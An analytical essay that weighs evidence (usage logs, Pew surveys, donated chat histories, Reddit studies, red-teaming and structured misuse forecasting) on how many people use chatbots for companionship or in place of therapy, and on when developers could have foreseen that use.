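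These small shares represent many people. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applies them to roughly 800 million weekly users, which gives about 1.2 million people a week showing signs of suicidal planning and the same number showing signs of emotional reliance, with some people in both groups. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

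The shares are even smaller when OpenAI counts messages instead of users. Signs of emotional attachment appeared in 0.03% of messages, a fifth of the share of users who showed them. The two suicide figures also use different definitions, because the 0.05% of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, while the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent.

OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. With conditions this rare, even a very accurate classifier can flag more people without the condition than with it. But a developer does not need a precise figure to foresee a use. By 27 October 2025, OpenAI had counted users who seemed too attached to ChatGPT and had announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen such attachment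 to any model it released after that.

### The newest ChatGPT data

OpenAI now publishes usage data regularly under the name Signals. The latest release, *Signals individual data* (2026), appeared on 26 October and covers messages sent between July 2024 and September 2026 on accounts that individuals manage. It is useful for following broad trends but much less useful for studying companionship.

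In the first version of Signals, OpenAI sampled 100,000 messages a month, sorted them into the same 24 categories, and merged those categories into seven broad topics. One of these topics, self-expression, combined small talk, personal reflection and games. A rise in self-expression could mean that more people were confiding in ChatGPT, or that more were playing word games with it.

OpenAI also rounded the shares to the nearest tenth of a percentage point. If 0.03% of messages show emotional attachment, a monthly sample would contain about 30 of them, but a published share would round to zero.

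The company also adds random noise to the counts, a technique called differential privacy. It set the privacy parameter, ε, to 2, so adding or removing any one message can change the probability of a given published result by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, apart from a tiny allowance for exceptions. The noise makes little difference to a large worldwide category but can distort figures for small groups, such as one topic in one American state.

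### A small group of heavy users

A topic's share of conversations does not show how many people raise it. If 1% of conversations are about loneliness, many people may have mentioned it once, or a few people may talk about little else. It is hard to tell which from Anthropic's 2025 sample, because it contained no more than 1.15 conversations per user in any affective category. Anthropic takes this as evidence that heavy users did not drive its results, but notes that such users may still exist.

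In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Each day they added the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages to a group of "power users", and they kept following everyone in it. They compared this group with randomly chosen users of the same feature, and analysed more than 3 million conversations in all.

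Their classifiers worked in two stages. Five broad ones tested for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. If one of these was positive, the researchers ran narrower classifiers linked to it, which tested, for example, whether the user sought support or the chatbot used a pet name. This saved computing power, since most conversations contained little emotion, but the narrower classifiers were never run on conversations that the broad ones missed.

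Emotional use was heavily concentrated in a minority of users. The researchers examined about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English. Most of the classifiers flagged fewer than 1% of the typical power user's conversations, or none. Positive results were regular only among the top tenth of users, and a few people had them in more than half of their conversations. An assessor looking only at the average could easily conclude that emotional use was too rare to matter.

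Phang and colleagues could partly check these labels against a survey that some users answered. Among about 400 people with both survey answers and labeled conversations, those who said they considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations that the classifiers marked as emotional. This supports the classifiers, although the people who chose to answer may have been unusual. The survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on mobile devices.

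Over time, emotional conversations stayed level or declined among most power users and increased among a small group. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or events in those people's lives had caused the increase.

Logs can also be misleading about a feature's effect. In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024, most of the classifiers gave positive results three to ten times as often for voice as for text. OpenAI and MIT also ran a 28-day trial in which they randomly assigned people to text or voice, and 981 people completed it. There, the chatbot's own messages showed emotional cues more often in text than in either of two voice versions. The difference in the logs may therefore come largely from who chooses to use voice and what they use it for, rather than from voice making people more emotional.

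By the end of the trial, the heaviest users socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. They chose how long to talk to it, so even this result does not prove that the extra time caused the change.

### Models whose makers hold no logs

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer normally receives no record of how people use it. Some of that use passes through intermediaries, and the best public data come from OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to hundreds of models from different companies.

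*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) of OpenRouter traffic. Roleplay accounted for about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models processed, far ahead of programming at 15–20%. For open-weight models made in China, roleplay was still the largest category, at about 33%. The researchers suggest that people prefer open-weight models for roleplay because these models often have fewer content filters.

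This 52% and Anthropic's figure of under 0.5% measure different things, so they don't show that companionship is a hundred times more common on open models. The roleplay category includes fantasy games, adult content and creative dialogue, and many of the people involved may not want company. Counting tokens also gives more weight to long sessions. An app usually resends the earlier conversation with each new message, so a single evening of roleplay can use more tokens than dozens of quick questions.

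The labels are fairly crude. OpenRouter classified about 0.25% of prompts and responses, all from customers who had agreed to share data for a discount. Its classifier used a general list of web topics and processed at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. Companion apps often begin each prompt with a description of the character, so the label may reflect only that description and not what the user wrote about their day.

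OpenRouter's data also exclude models that people run on their own computers. Someone who wants a private companion has a good reason to run one that way, so the data could understate companion use as easily as overstate it.

The data are still good evidence that roleplay is a foreseeable use of an open-weight model. The developer of such a model may have no logs, but since December 2025 it has been able to read in a public report that roleplay is the largest use of such models. The data are also relevant to developers of closed models, because closed models handled 42% of all roleplay tokens on OpenRouter in the most recent weeks that Aubakirova and colleagues studied.

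### What the logs leave out

Logs record how people used an existing product, which may differ from the one a developer is about to release. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that messages about creating, analysing or finding images and other media rose to 7.8% of the total after the company released a new image generator in April 2026. Logs from March could not have shown that increase. Similarly, logs from a text chatbot with no memory are weak evidence of how people will treat one that speaks and remembers personal details about them.

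A developer's logs also cover only its own products. If someone uses ChatGPT for recipes and Replika for companionship, OpenAI's logs will contain only the recipes. A developer's published figures can leave out some of its own products too. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) covers consumer plans but not enterprise and education products. If a school gives its pupils ChatGPT through an education plan and some of them confide in it, the figures will not include them.

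Signals makes teenage use look rarer than it is, which is a particular problem because several of the lawsuits against OpenAI concern teenagers. OpenAI (2026) excludes anyone who declares an age under 18, and a fifteen-year-old who claims to be twenty counts as an adult. Claude's website is open only to adults, so Anthropic describes its findings as adult use, though some of the users are presumably under 18. Signals also leaves out people who have opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data, some of whom may have done so because they discuss very private things.

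Whether someone is using AI as a substitute for therapy depends on their motive, which is the hardest thing to determine from a transcript. In Anthropic's 2026 study, 22% of people asking for guidance mentioned also seeking support elsewhere, such as from friends, family, professionals or websites. Others told Claude that they were using AI because they could not find or afford a professional. These remarks are evidence that substitution happens, but they come only from people who thought to explain themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whom people would have asked if Claude had not been there.

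A person's reason for talking to a chatbot can also change during a conversation. In its 2025 study, Anthropic noticed that long coaching and counselling conversations sometimes turned into companionship, although the user had not come for that. Someone who starts by preparing for a job interview and ends up talking for company might not be able to say which use the conversation was.

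## What surveys, donated chats and forum posts show

Researchers who cannot see a developer's logs can survey people, collect chats that people donate, or read what they post online. In the best recent survey of American adults, 10% said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% said they use them for companionship. Donated chats suggest that many more people have companion-like conversations than would name companionship as their main purpose. Forum posts don't reliably show how common either use is, but they can show early on that a use exists and is growing.

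### Surveys of adults and teenagers

The strongest surveys choose people at random from the whole population instead of inviting volunteers. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. When asked whether they ever use a chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, 49% said they do. The researchers then asked these users whether they ever use AI chatbots for various purposes, including "emotional support or advice" and "companionship".

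*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) asked teenagers what they had ever used chatbots for. The survey item closest to companionship was casual conversation.

| Group | Period | Sample | Emotional support or advice | Companionship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 | 10% | 4% |
| US adults who use chatbots | 17–23 February 2026 | 2,605 | 20% | 8% |
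| US teenagers aged 13–17 | 25 September–9 October 2025 | 1,458 | 12% | 16% (casual conversation) |

The first two rows describe the same people. Leaving out adults who never use chatbots doubles both figures, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which group it covers.

Pew's margin of error of 1.6 percentage points for its adult sample applies to shares near 50%. For a share of 4%, the margin is roughly 0.6 points. Even the low end, about 3.4%, represents about nine million American adults, which is enough to make companionship a foreseeable use of a chatbot. Emotional support is more common among the young, with one in five adults under 30 getting it from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

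Neither survey measures how often chatbots replace therapy. "Emotional support or advice" covers both a person working through depression and one asking whether to text an ex, and the published questions do not cover whether anyone would otherwise have seen a professional. Some mental health use may also be counted as medical advice, which 20% of adults get from chatbots.

### "Ever" and "regularly"

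Pew asked how often people use chatbots in general, but not how often they use them for companionship. A woman who tells a chatbot about her day every evening and a man who chatted with one twice during a long layover would both answer yes to Pew's question about companionship.

The share of adults counted as chatbot users depends heavily on the frequency threshold. About half use chatbots at all, 34% use them at least several times a week, and 24% use them daily. If companionship followed the same pattern, about 2% of adults would use chatbots for it every day. That is only a guess, because people who want company may return more often than people who use chatbots for other purposes.

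The wording also means we can't safely conclude that teenagers seek emotional support slightly more than adults do. The teenagers' figure counts anyone who has ever done so, including a sixteen-year-old who tried it once at fourteen. Adults were asked what they do now, so an adult who had stopped should answer no.

In August 2024, Pew asked adults "Have you ever used" a chatbot, and 33% said they had. In 2026 it asked "Do you ever use" one, and 49% said they did. The newer wording leaves out people who have stopped, so the change in wording cannot explain the growth.

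### Who answers, and what they leave out

Random selection does not guarantee a representative sample, because people can decline. Only about 3% of the people Pew invited to join its panel were counted in the 2026 survey, after refusals and dropouts at each stage. Pew corrects for this by giving more weight to under-represented groups, using characteristics such as age, education, religion and frequency of internet use, but not loneliness. If lonely people are less likely to join survey panels, the 4% is too low.

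Pew's contractor recruited the teenagers through their parents, and the results represent only those who live with a parent. The survey leaves out teenagers in foster care or on the street, some of whom may have more reason than most to confide in a chatbot.

People may also under-report a use that embarrasses them. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* reports that in a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 39% thought chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% thought they do more to help. According to Pew Research Center, 49% of adults under 30, the group most likely to seek emotional support from chatbots, thought chatbots hurt these users. Some of these young adults may be reluctant to admit to a habit that their friends consider harmful. Manoli and colleagues describe earlier research in which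 Replika users hesitated to tell others about their attachment. Pew ran its February survey mostly online, which probably helps, since people find it easier to report an embarrassing habit on a form than to an interviewer.

Surveys that ask people about someone else's chatbot use are less reliable than surveys that ask users themselves. About half of parents believe their teenager uses chatbots, while 64% of teenagers say they do. A developer that relied on parents' reports would miss a good deal of teenage use, and parents probably know even less about what their children discuss with chatbots.

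### Why samples of chatbot users overstate

Many studies of companionship recruit volunteers who already use chatbots heavily. This helps researchers learn what companionship users are like, but it is a poor way to estimate how many there are. Suppose 80 of a chatbot's 1,000 users use it for companionship, the same 8% as in Pew's survey. A study that admits only people who spend at least three hours a week with the chatbot might exclude 800 of the 1,000 users, but only 30 of the 80 companionship users. Companionship users would then make up 50 of the remaining 200, or 25%, which is about three times the true share even if everyone answered truthfully.

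Where researchers advertise can also make a sample less representative. Manoli and colleagues recruited participants on Prolific, a paid-study website, and in Facebook, Reddit and Discord groups for users of each chatbot. Someone who joins a Replika group probably cares more about their Replika than the typical user does. A larger sample recruited the same way would not help, because it would overrepresent the same kind of people.

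Such studies can also understate the habit if people who are ashamed of it don't take part, but I expect most samples of heavy users to overstate it.

### What Character.AI users said and did

A survey answer can be honest and still miss much of what a person does. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, studied this among 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, and measured companionship in three ways:

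- Participants chose one main reason for using chatbots from a list of four. Only 11.8% chose companionship.
- They described their relationship with their most-used chatbot in their own words. Here, 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner".
- A group of 237 participants donated 4,664 chat sessions, which language models summarised and classified. Among people who had not named companionship as their main use, 47.8% had at least one companion-like conversation.

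These results are consistent with people answering honestly. A man who uses Character.AI mainly for fantasy stories, and who once told a character about his divorce, would be right to choose entertainment as his main reason and would also be in the 47.8%. The survey question allowed only one purpose, although 41.4% described their chatbot relationship in ways that fit several.

The threshold of "at least one conversation" is also very low. Donors gave an average of about 20 sessions each. If a classifier wrongly labelled 3% of ordinary sessions as companionship, and its mistakes were independent, a person with 20 ordinary sessions would have a 46% chance of at least one wrong label. Human checkers agreed with the study's classifications 93% of the time, which is good for a single session but still allows this kind of error.

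The 47.8% is hard to reconcile with the study's finding that 92.9% of all donors had at least one companion-like conversation. About 133 participants named companionship as their main use. Even if all of them donated chats and had such a conversation, and 47.8% of the other 104 donors did too, the overall share would be only about 77%. One of the two figures must be wrong or measure something other than what its description suggests. The study is still good evidence that a question about main purpose misses a lot of companion-like use, but the 47.8% is too unreliable to quote as a measure of how much.

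Fiction also complicates the count. Romantic or intimate roleplay appeared in 68.0% of the donated sessions, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of it may be part of a story rather than an attempt to maintain a relationship. A transcript of such roleplay does not show whether the user is lonely or just enjoys the fiction.

The donors were also unusual. They had to install a browser extension and download files, for which they received an extra $20. They chose which conversations to share, so they could easily have withheld the most private ones. Everyone in the study had used the app for more than a month and talked to at least three characters, so the study leaves out people who tried it once and left. Pew found that only 3% of American adults use Character.AI.

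The study is more useful on who seeks companionship. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship as their main use of the chatbot, and people who named it reported lower well-being. The study surveyed people only once, so it cannot show whether the chatbot made people unhappy or unhappy people sought it out. Either way, a developer should expect isolated people to be more common among its companionship users than among its users in general. It should also expect some companionship users to be in danger, because suicidal thoughts came up in 18.0% of the conversations in which people disclosed the most.

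### How ChatGPT histories changed over time

People's use of a chatbot can change after they have had it for a year, and a single survey would miss this. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) draws on the ChatGPT histories of 300 people in the United States, Germany, Italy, Spain and France. The participants obtained their data through the right of access in the EU's data protection law, then donated it. The histories contain about 825,000 turns, each a user's message and ChatGPT's reply, from December 2022 to January 2026.

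The donors wrote most of their messages before they heard of the study. This is an advantage over WildChat, whose users knew from the start that others would see their conversations. The donated conversations averaged 6 turns, compared with 2.6 among WildChat's most active users.

The researchers had GPT-4o label each turn by the role the person gave ChatGPT. Overall, ChatGPT was an advisor in 47.6% of turns, an assistant in 38.1% and a companion in 14.2%. The researchers then tracked the companion role over time using two measures, which give very different impressions.

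| Measure | Around May 2024 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with at least one companion turn in the month | About 40% | Nearly 70% |
| Companion turns as a share of the average participant's turns | 5.7% | 9.1% |

By mid-2025 most participants sometimes treated ChatGPT as a companion, but few of their messages were of that kind. Both rows accurately describe the same chats, but a regulator shown only the first would be more alarmed than one shown only the second.

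The figure in the first row can also rise just because people use ChatGPT more. If every turn has a 5% chance of being companion-like, a person with 10 turns a month has a 40% chance of at least one such turn, and a person with 20 turns has a 64% chance. The second row does not have this problem, so it is better evidence that companion-like use grew.

Its weakness is the labelling, because GPT-4o's label for the user's role matched the human label only 72% of the time in a test on 262 turns. A constant error rate would not create a trend by itself, but ChatGPT's style was changing. The share of its messages that contained human-like language, such as claims to be glad or sorry, rose from 30% to around 60%, while the share of users' messages that did so stayed between 20% and 30%. GPT-4o saw the whole conversation when it labelled the user's role, so ChatGPT's warmer replies may have led it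 to label some ordinary requests as companionship.

The companion role accounted for 14.2% of all turns in the dataset, which is higher than the average participant's share in either period. This suggests that heavier users devoted a larger share of their turns to companionship. Phang and colleagues similarly found that emotional use was concentrated among a few of OpenAI's heaviest voice users. Speech also seems to matter, since people treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35.2% of spoken turns and 13.7% of other turns, although people who want company may simply prefer speaking to typing.

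Companionship and mental health use also overlapped in the donated chats. When people treated ChatGPT as a companion, roleplay was the most common topic (43.3% of conversations), followed by mental health (24.3%).

Karnam and colleagues included only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Anyone who tried ChatGPT in 2023, disliked it and left is therefore missing from the sample, so the trend describes only people who stayed. The researchers do not present their figures as estimates for all users, and a sample of 300 paid volunteers could not support such estimates.

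### Three years of posts on r/ChatGPT

Forum posts have the longest public record of the three kinds of evidence. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPT opened the day after ChatGPT did. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the forum's first three years. Software grouped the posts by meaning rather than by a preset list of uses, and a language model then checked which posts belonged to each group. One group was about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy, and another was about feelings of attachment or companionship.

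Therapy posts rose from 0.7% of the forum's posts in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Companionship posts rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. The forum averaged about 125 posts a day over the study, so 3.0% would be around four posts a day.

The share of posts about a use doesn't show how common that use is, because people post about what they find new, upsetting or wonderful. Posts about programming declined over the three years, although people clearly still used ChatGPT to write code. Dai and colleagues suggest that this use had become too routine to mention, or that the discussion had moved to more specialised forums. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy could likewise increase because the subject became more controversial, even if the number of people doing it stayed the same.

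When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, the forum filled with complaints. At least 30.5% of them involved emotional engagement with the chatbot, although OpenAI's own study had put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages. Dai and colleagues seem right to take the gap as some evidence of how much this use matters to the people concerned, which a count of messages would not show.

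Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, white and educated. The researchers left out posts with fewer than two comments to filter out spam, but this would also have removed posts by lonely people whom nobody answered.

Forum posts are better evidence of motives than logs, because people often explain in them why they use a chatbot. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, read Reddit discussions to find out why people turn to chatbots for emotional support. The reasons included constant availability, anonymity, freedom from judgement and not wanting to burden anyone. Some people used chatbots in place of friends, therapists or religious communities. The researchers do not claim these people are typical, but the accounts are evidence that substitution happens. People also discussed faith and the meaning of life with chatbots, a use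 many developers would probably not have listed.

### How a change point works

Dai and colleagues found that therapy posts began to rise around 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. They used change-point detection, which finds when a trend changes direction. The method fits a line to the daily share of posts and allows it to bend on certain dates. A date is a change point if a bend there makes the line fit the data much better.

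Their line has this formula:

share on day t = β₀ + γ₁ × max(0, t − τ₁) + γ₂ × max(0, t − τ₂) + …

β₀ is the starting level, each τ is a date on which the line may bend, and each γ is the change in slope at that date. The expression max(0, t − τ) is zero until day τ and then grows by one each day, so a bend affects only the days after it. If the share was flat at 0.7% until 13 May 2024 and then rose in a straight line to 3.0% at the end of November 2025, γ for 13 May 2024 would be about 0.004 percentage points a day.

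The researchers smoothed the data with a 30-day average and used software to place bends in the trend line, adding them until another one barely improved the fit. They repeated the analysis on 100 random resamples of the posts and kept a bend only if it appeared in at least half of them. The bend on 13 May 2024 met this threshold for both therapy and companionship.

The 13 May date is less precise than it looks, because Dai and colleagues allowed the trend to bend only on the release dates of twelve major models. The next release after GPT-4o's on 13 May was on 30 July 2024, so if the rise began in early June, the method would probably still have dated it to 13 May. The date also doesn't prove that GPT-4o caused the rise, and the researchers make no formal causal claim. OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT's memory feature in April 2024, which could also have encouraged people to confide in ChatGPT.

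### When the use became knowable

A change point marks when a trend began, which can be long before anyone could have noticed it. On 14 May 2024, there was only one day of data after the change point, so no method could have detected it. Dai and colleagues found it using eighteen more months of posts. A claimant would be misusing this result to argue that OpenAI should have known about the rise on the day it began.

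The same study supports better dates, though each one is for a different piece of knowledge.

| Date | Evidence | What a careful developer could have learned |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Enough posts about ChatGPT as a therapist to form their own group | People were using it this way |
| August 2024 | OpenAI's published safety assessment of GPT-4o, which discussed emotional reliance | Users might become attached to the model |
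| 29 October 2024 | Enough new posts to trigger an automatic alert | Therapy was taking up a growing share of posts |

The alert comes from a monitoring method that the researchers built and ran on the old posts in order, as if they were arriving live. It compares new posts with earlier ones and raises an alert when a topic has clearly grown by more than 5%. The statistical test limits the chance of a false alarm to 10%, however long the monitor runs.

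The October date relies partly on hindsight, because the researchers chose to monitor therapy already knowing that people had come to use ChatGPT for it. A team in 2024 would have had 64 groups of posts to choose from, and one about gratitude towards ChatGPT would have raised an alert at around the same time. Still, anyone who remembered ELIZA would have had a good reason to choose therapy. The method also failed completely with groups formed in March 2023, because they described later therapy posts too poorly, but it worked with groups formed in April 2024.

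OpenAI may have known about such use before the monitor would have detected it. Dai and colleagues quote its chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote in August 2025 that the company had "been closely tracking" it "for the past year or so". That would mean OpenAI knew by about August 2024, a month before Adam Raine started using ChatGPT. The company also had its own logs, where a trend should be visible earlier than in a few Reddit posts a day.

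March 2023 is the relevant date for deciding whether it was foreseeable that people would use ChatGPT as a therapist, because a use can be foreseeable without growing. The later dates are relevant to a different argument, that OpenAI should have realised the use was becoming more important and acted more urgently.

### The Harvard Business Review ranking

The best-known claim about therapy and companionship also comes largely from forum posts. Marc Zao-Sanders's *How People Are Really Using Gen AI in 2025* (Harvard Business Review, April 2025) ranked 100 uses and put therapy and companionship first. Readers can easily mistake this ranking for evidence that most people use chatbots for these purposes.

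A ranking shows the order of uses but not how common each one is. With 100 uses on the list, one that accounted for 2% of posts could come first if each of the others accounted for just under 1%. The order also depends on how the author divides up the uses. Therapy and companionship share one entry, which helps that entry reach the top, while splitting programming into writing, fixing and explaining code would push each part down. Dai and colleagues found 2,253 posts about therapy and 2,926 about companionship, but only 364 about both, which suggests that the two are mostly separate subjects.

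A survey of the general population produces nearly the opposite order. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* lists nine purposes. Searching for information, which hardly anyone would write a Reddit post about, is first, at 42% of adults. Emotional support is eighth and companionship is last.

The ranking is much better evidence that developers had notice of these uses than of how common the uses were. After a leading business magazine reported that therapy and companionship were the top use of generative AI, a chatbot developer could no longer plausibly claim to be unaware that people might use its product this way.

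## Testing and structured forecasting before release

Before releasing a model, its developer can test fairly well how it responds to a person who confides in it, but can only estimate how many people will do so. Such tests are therefore much better evidence that a use is possible than of how common it will be.

Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately probe a model for harmful or unexpected behaviour, often conflates whether a model can serve a use with whether people will use it that way. A tester can describe a low mood, ask for help, and learn within ten minutes whether the model can provide therapy. Whether people will use it for therapy depends largely on factors outside the model, such as the product's price, the waiting time for a therapist, and whether the chatbot retains earlier conversations.

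How well a model performs a task doesn't establish whether people will use it for that task. A chatbot may write excellent Latin sermons that hardly anyone asks for, and people confided in ELIZA even though it had nothing useful to offer a troubled person. A developer that finds its model gives poor emotional support therefore can't conclude that people won't seek support from it. If anything, the developer should be worried by the finding, because people may well use the model this way, with bad results.

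### What expert testers can find

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on the model behind ChatGPT at the time, describes the model's red-teaming. More than 100 outside testers, with backgrounds in 29 countries, tried versions of the model between early March and late June 2024. The ten testers in the first group could send only one message per conversation. Later groups had up to 65 people and held longer conversations, but only the last group used the iPhone app that customers would use. The topics included self-harm and anthropomorphism (treating a machine as if it were human).

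Testing before release can reveal behaviour that nobody had listed. During tests of GPT-4o, the model on rare occasions began to imitate the user's voice. OpenAI then built a classifier that detects unapproved voices and ends the conversation. One instance is enough to show that a behaviour is possible, so the small number of testers doesn't matter here.

When testers don't encounter a use, that is weak evidence that it won't occur after release. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened attachment to it. A random sample of 100 weekly users would have an 86% chance (0.9985¹⁰⁰) of including nobody from that group. Real testers are less representative than a random sample because they are specialists, know they are testing, and stop when the project ends. Two weeks of testing doesn't put them in the position of a widower who has talked to the chatbot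 every evening since the funeral.

A tester's finding may be weak evidence of how ordinary people will use a model. If a tester spends three days coaxing a model into declaring its love, the developer learns that the model can do it, but not how many customers will ask. The result can still help show that a use was foreseeable if ordinary people would plausibly want what the tester was trying to get.

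### Simulated users

Some harms, such as dependence, may appear only after dozens of messages, and testing conversations that long with people is slow and expensive. Developers and researchers therefore use one language model to simulate a user talking to the model under test, and usually a third model to grade the transcript.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) uses simulated users, each following a written description that includes a psychological vulnerability and a main intention. Each simulated user is instructed to steer the conversation towards that intention without ever stating it. Graders then rate, among other things, whether the chatbot encourages unhealthy dependence.

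Simulated users can be unrealistic in ways that affect the result. *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle mental health conversations, found that its early simulated users wrote grammatical, multi-paragraph messages, thanked the chatbot profusely and sometimes described their state of mind between asterisks. People in distress rarely write like that. The developers then told the simulated users to leave if they felt they had nothing more to gain from the chatbot, and many left in apparent frustration. For a more systematic check, *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) provides a framework for comparing simulated users with real ones on the emotions they express, what they reveal about themselves and what they already know.

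Asking people whether a simulated conversation looks natural is a weaker check. In *CompanionSim* (2026), participants rated the chatbots in simulated companionship chats as slightly more natural than those in 70 real-world conversations. But the only real conversations that scored significantly lower were 39 from r/replika, a forum for Replika users. These were the closest in the sample to actual companionship use, so real companionship chats may be more awkward than simulated ones. Participants also rated the chatbots' naturalness, which doesn't show whether the simulated users behaved like people.

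Even a perfectly realistic simulated user could not show whether people will adopt a use, because the tester decides what the simulated user wants. If a developer writes 100 characters and makes 30 of them lonely, about 30% of the simulated conversations will concern loneliness, but that percentage does not predict how often real users will discuss it.

### Small trials with real people

A trial can provide evidence of what people will do with a model, because participants choose how to use it. In its A/B tests, OpenAI gives a new model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use.

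Even a modest trial should reveal a common use. In Pew's survey of American chatbot users, 8% wanted company. At that rate, a trial with 500 participants would include about 40 such users. A rare use is much easier to miss. If only 0.15% of users show a pattern, there is a 47% chance that none of the 500 will. By the "rule of three", the developer would need about 2,000 participants for a 95% chance of including at least one user who does.

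The developer also has to look for the use, because a thumbs-up from someone who got help with a spreadsheet looks the same as one from someone the chatbot talked out of seeing a doctor. A two-week trial can't show how people use the product in their third month. Volunteers for early access are probably keener on new technology than most customers, so they are a poor guide to how a reluctant or isolated person will use the product.

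### Predicting misuse on paper

Medical device makers have to predict misuse before they sell a device. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of such devices, requires them to document both the intended use and the reasonably foreseeable misuse. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse almost the same way as ISO/IEC Guide 51. Agarwal (2023), in *ISO 14971 Fundamentals*, observes that industry does not understand the concept well.

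A companion standard, IEC 62366-1, covers usability engineering, which means designing a device around how people will actually handle it. A general chatbot is usually not a medical device, so neither standard binds its provider, but the method is easy to borrow:

1. List the users, the settings in which they will use the product, and the tasks the provider offers them.
2. For each combination, ask what an ordinary person might do next that the instructions don't cover or even forbid.
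3. Look up known problems with similar products, a step that the consultancy Emergo by UL recommends.
4. Record what could go wrong and how to test for it.

*Begin Your Risk Analysis with Intended Use and Foreseeable Misuse* recommends repeating such an analysis throughout the product's design. For a chatbot that its provider advertises for writing and study, part of the result might look like this:

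| User and setting | Task offered | Predictable departure | Reason to expect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker at a desk | Drafting an email to a manager | Asks whether to resign and describes dreading every morning | The email was already about the problem |
| Student alone the night before an exam | Explaining a proof | Describes a panic and asks for help calming down | The chatbot is open and everyone else is asleep |
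| Adult at home, on a waiting list for therapy | Explaining what cognitive behavioural therapy is | Asks the chatbot to run a session every week | It is free and there is no wait |
| Therapy patient on a phone between appointments | Summarising notes for the next appointment | Stops booking appointments, despite the disclaimer | It answers at once and costs less |

The last two rows describe therapy substitution. The analysis identified them from tasks that almost any general chatbot offers, without using logs. The reasons in the last column are still only arguments, so a developer should support them with evidence, such as the history of ELIZA and Replika.

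IEC 62366-1 distinguishes use error from abnormal use, and using a chatbot in place of a therapist doesn't fit clearly into either category. A use error, such as misreading a dose, is an action or a failure to act that leads to a result the maker didn't intend or the user didn't expect. Someone who uses a chatbot for therapy gets roughly what they expect. Abnormal use is a deliberate departure from normal use that the maker can't reasonably control any further through the user interface. The person does ignore the disclaimer deliberately, but the provider can still change how the chatbot replies. ISO 14971's broader term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", avoids this difficulty because it requires only that the behaviour was readily predictable.

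Tables like this can grow without limit. The Johner Institute, which advises device makers, suggests that any action that has occurred once would have to count as reasonably foreseeable. That test may work for an infusion pump, but people have probably used a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users in nearly every possible way at least once. A developer therefore has to rank the rows by severity and likelihood, and the likelihoods are largely guesses until people start using the product. Hindsight is also a problem, because anyone who draws up the table in 2026 already knows to include therapy.

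### Asking people or models for a list of uses

Language models can also suggest uses and harms. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) built *Farsight*, a tool for people writing a prompt for a new AI application. It shows them news reports of related AI incidents and uses a language model to suggest possible uses, the people they would affect and the harms that could follow. In a study with 42 participants, people became better at identifying harms by themselves after using it. *ExploreGen* (Herdel and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to generate uses of facial recognition and classify their risk under the EU's AI Act. The 25 practitioners who reviewed the results found the uses realistic, although many were new to them.

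Both studies show that a model can quickly produce a plausible list of uses, so a developer can hardly claim it had no way to make one. But a use that seems realistic to 25 practitioners may never be widely adopted. Neither study compared its list with what people later did, and published comparisons of this kind are hard to find.

Developers could check their own lists of predicted uses with fairly little effort. Suppose a model lists 200 uses before release, and a year later ten unadvertised uses have turned out to matter. If eight of the ten were on the list, it included 80% of the uses that mattered, but those eight made up only 4% of its entries. An engineer deciding what to test would learn little from such a list.

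A list of expected uses would be more useful if each entry had a probability, a share of users and a date. For example, a developer might forecast a 70% chance that, within six months, at least 1% of users will seek emotional support from the model in a given week. It could score the forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and this forecast would score 0.09 if it came true and 0.49 if it didn't. One score is little evidence, but the average over fifty forecasts would show whether to trust the developer's judgment of what is likely.

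### GPT-4o as a test of foresight

GPT-4o is a rare case in which a developer published an early observation about attachment and later explained how it had missed a related problem. In the system card of 8 August 2024, OpenAI reported that during early red-teaming and internal user testing, some people had used language that might indicate they were forming a connection with the model, such as "This is our last day together."

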